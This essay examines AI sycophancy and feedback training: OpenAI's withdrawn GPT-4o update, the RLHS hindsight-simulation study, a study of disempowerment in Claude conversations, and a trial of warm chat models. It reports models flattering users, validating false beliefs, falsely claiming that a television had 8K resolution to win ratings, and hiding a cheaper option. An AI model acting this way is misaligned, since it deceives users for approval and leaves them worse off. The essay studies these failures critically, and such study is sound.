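On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

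The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that isolated the effect of the ratings. They probably contributed, but how much is unclear.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and an A/B test of whether people like an answer can't measure what happens when they act on it.

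In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with advice that leaves them worse off yet still satisfied.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the likely consequences of advice before asking for their approval. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". They argue that immediate feedback creates a problem of the kind described by Goodhart's law, because it rewards an assistant for making users expect a good outcome. Their argument compares two quantities:

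foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given the predictions of a model that was not shown the conversation

Suppose one chatbot accurately describes a television worth 6 to a customer, and another describes a television worth 3 to her as if it were worth 9. If she rates the chatbots before buying, the second scores higher, 9 to 6. If she rates them after using both televisions, the second scores lower, 3 to 6. Exaggeration raises the foresight value but changes the hindsight value only if it leads her to buy something different.

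They tested this mainly on shopping advice. A customer chooses between three products, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot has the full list of features, while the customer has to ask. She has one absolute requirement and, in some versions, also wants the lowest price. In one example, she needed a television with 8K resolution:

| Television | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's list |
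|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution and recommended it as the cheapest. One trained with hindsight recommended C.

Liang and colleagues define the customer's "true utility" as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77. If B lacks 8K resolution, buying it scores −1. This standard corrects mistakes about how to get what she wants, as Harsanyi did with Ron's medicine, but assumes she was right to want 8K.

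During training, a large language model played the customer, predicted the outcome and chose between the service of two chatbots. It chose right after the conversations when giving immediate feedback, but with "partial hindsight" it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

In one version of the experiment, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback received average ratings of about 4.9 out of 5 from simulated customers, but their average true utility was −0.71. At least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, since only those purchases score below zero. Training with partial hindsight raised average utility to 0.18 and lowered ratings to about 3.8. The lower ratings are unsurprising, since an honest chatbot sometimes has to tell customers that nothing on sale suits them. Liang and colleagues found a similar gain in utility with restaurant recommendations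 and advice on online courses.

They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in the United States. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

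| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company comparing them on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. But the chatbot trained on immediate feedback left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

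Participants in this study read about the outcome on a screen. They didn't choose their requirements, spend their own money or live with a television, and most finished in about five minutes. People can be expected to lower a rating when they learn that a claim was false. The more useful finding is that training on simulated verdicts produced a chatbot that served real people better. The study can't show whether hindsight would work as well when the outcome is a year in a new job and the user's verdict depends on her memory of it.

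### What the simulation assumes

The method relies on a separate prediction of what will happen. The simulator's input excludes the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. The prediction may still be wrong. With the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator, average utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than −0.71. But the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. If a simulator wrongly predicted that blunt messages mend quarrels, training would reward blunt messages.

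The simulated customers also have to behave like real ones. Liang and colleagues tested this by having 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The language model chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and its actions, such as which product it bought, matched people's 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for simple purchases, but ten scenarios is a small test. A majority vote also hides disagreement, and people disagree much more about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a husband, than about whether a television has the right resolution.

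The simulation also has to run for long enough. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before, and the benefit from one step can vary by at most R, stopping after N steps can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a day, γ is 0.9 and R is 1. After ten simulated days, the days not simulated could still change the comparison by 3.1 points out of a possible 10. After fifty, they could change it by only 0.05. This is reassuring if later days count for less and less, but someone deciding whether to have a child would probably give the later years as much weight as the first few weeks.

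Even an accurate simulation may show the customer only the outcome of her own choice. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. It met her requirement, so she had no complaint, but her true utility was 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which can still reward a chatbot for concealing prices. Similarly, someone pleased with a job may never learn of a better one that her assistant failed to mention.

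A developer could avoid simulation by waiting for real consequences, but it rarely hears about them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the closest available substitute, the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a long answer and complains. The method computes how probable each word of that answer would have been if the model had seen her complaint in advance. Training then lowers the future probability of the words that the complaint made less probable. The paper calls this "hindsight", but it uses only the next message. It can detect an ignored instruction, but not a draft that the user likes at first and regrets the next day, unless she comes back to say so.

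### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such regret in use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations seldom reveal a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. The risk of inaccurate beliefs is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's belief that the government is following him. A user who repeatedly asks whether she is a good person risks adopting value judgements that aren't authentically her own, and one who hands her personal decisions to the assistant risks acting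 in ways that don't fit her values.

One study used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms studied was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. The classifier also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of all conversations) or acted against their values (0.018%). In some of the latter conversations, users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then told Claude that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

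To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated interaction. Where there were signs that harm had followed, the ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who had acted against their values, or had made judgements that weren't their own, gave a thumbs-up much less often than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave one more often than average.

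The low ratings are weaker evidence for asking people after they have acted than they seem, because they are partly a result of how the researchers found these cases. The classifier often identified an action as contrary to the user's values because she expressed regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The classifier would probably have missed a user who sent a message that didn't reflect her values and was delighted with the result.

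The ratings are also voluntary. If 100 people send messages that an assistant drafted and 40 regret it, but only five return to the same conversation to say so, the record would contain only five cases of regret. Any thumbs-up the other 35 had already given would still count in the assistant's favour. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound. They also note that each rating applies to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer. People who ask for reassurance may give higher ratings whatever answer they get.

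The classifier makes mistakes too. Its rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A conversation that people rated mild and the classifier rated moderate would count as close agreement, yet it would wrongly enter the group whose approval the researchers compared with the average. The classifier also had only the user's side. If a user says that her boyfriend reads her messages and the assistant calls him controlling, no one can tell from the transcript whether the assistant was right.

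The researchers also tested whether a preference model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, so the model didn't favor them the way Claude's users apparently did, but using it wouldn't have protected users from them either.

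### When the user goes on approving

Feedback after the outcome is most useful when the user made a mistaken forecast and can recognise the mistake. For example, she may find that the television lacks 8K resolution, or that a message meant to mend things has hurt her sister. An assistant could ask a week later how the message was received, and a developer that trained on the answers would have less reason to reward false confidence. Sharma and colleagues suggest check-ins of this kind. As with regretted evenings, any one answer should count for little, since her sister may have had a bad day.

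Feedback given after the outcome is less reliable for the users who adopted false beliefs. Some came to believe that the police were watching them, or that people who had died were alive and stalking them, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. They lost money, damaged relationships and got into legal trouble, but most said they still held the beliefs and did not express regret. A rating given after these consequences would still have favoured the assistant.

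A false belief can survive the outcome because it affects how the person interprets the outcome. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the woman that her sister is manipulating her, and she stops answering her sister's calls. Her sister writes a hurt letter, which she takes as more manipulation. When the assistant asks a month later whether its advice was good, she sincerely says yes. The same problem arises with the user who comes to believe the moon-landing story and approves of the videos that convinced her.

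Simulated hindsight has an advantage here, because the simulator need not share her belief. It could predict that the calls were friendly and that she would lose a sister who loved her, and training could penalise the advice even though she approves of it. But then her approval no longer decides whether the advice was good. The developer's model has to judge what is true about her sister, with nothing like the television's list of features to check against. The mathematics of *RLHS* also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout. If the advice has changed what she wants from her family, someone has to choose, even with hindsight, whether to judge the outcome by her old preferences or her new ones.

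Dependence raises a similar difficulty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of a chat model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4. Ratings from a first conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm model later.

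The same people became sadder about conversations ending, and users of the friendlier versions ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship. A developer that asked users after four weeks how engaging the assistant was would learn to make it less friendly, but if it asked whether they wanted to continue, it might learn to make it friendlier. Both questions come after the experience, so waiting to collect feedback doesn't determine which answer to train on.

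About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, and a late survey could reveal their mixed feelings. Another 45% came to both like it and want it more, so they would presumably approve on either question. Yet Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in emotional or social health between participants who used the friendlier versions and those who used the colder ones, so the extra attachment had no apparent benefit on that measure. A hedonist could still count the pleasure of the conversations as a benefit, but would want to know how people would otherwise have spent the time.

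Relying on an assistant isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. Suppose the woman now has the assistant write all her messages to her sister, and the two get on better than before. She approves every time, and her forecasts are correct. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether writing to her sister was only a way to keep the peace or part of what she valued in being close to her. Her answer to Edelman's question about the clone, whether she would gladly hand the job over if the results were the same, is better evidence of this than another rating of how the message turned out.
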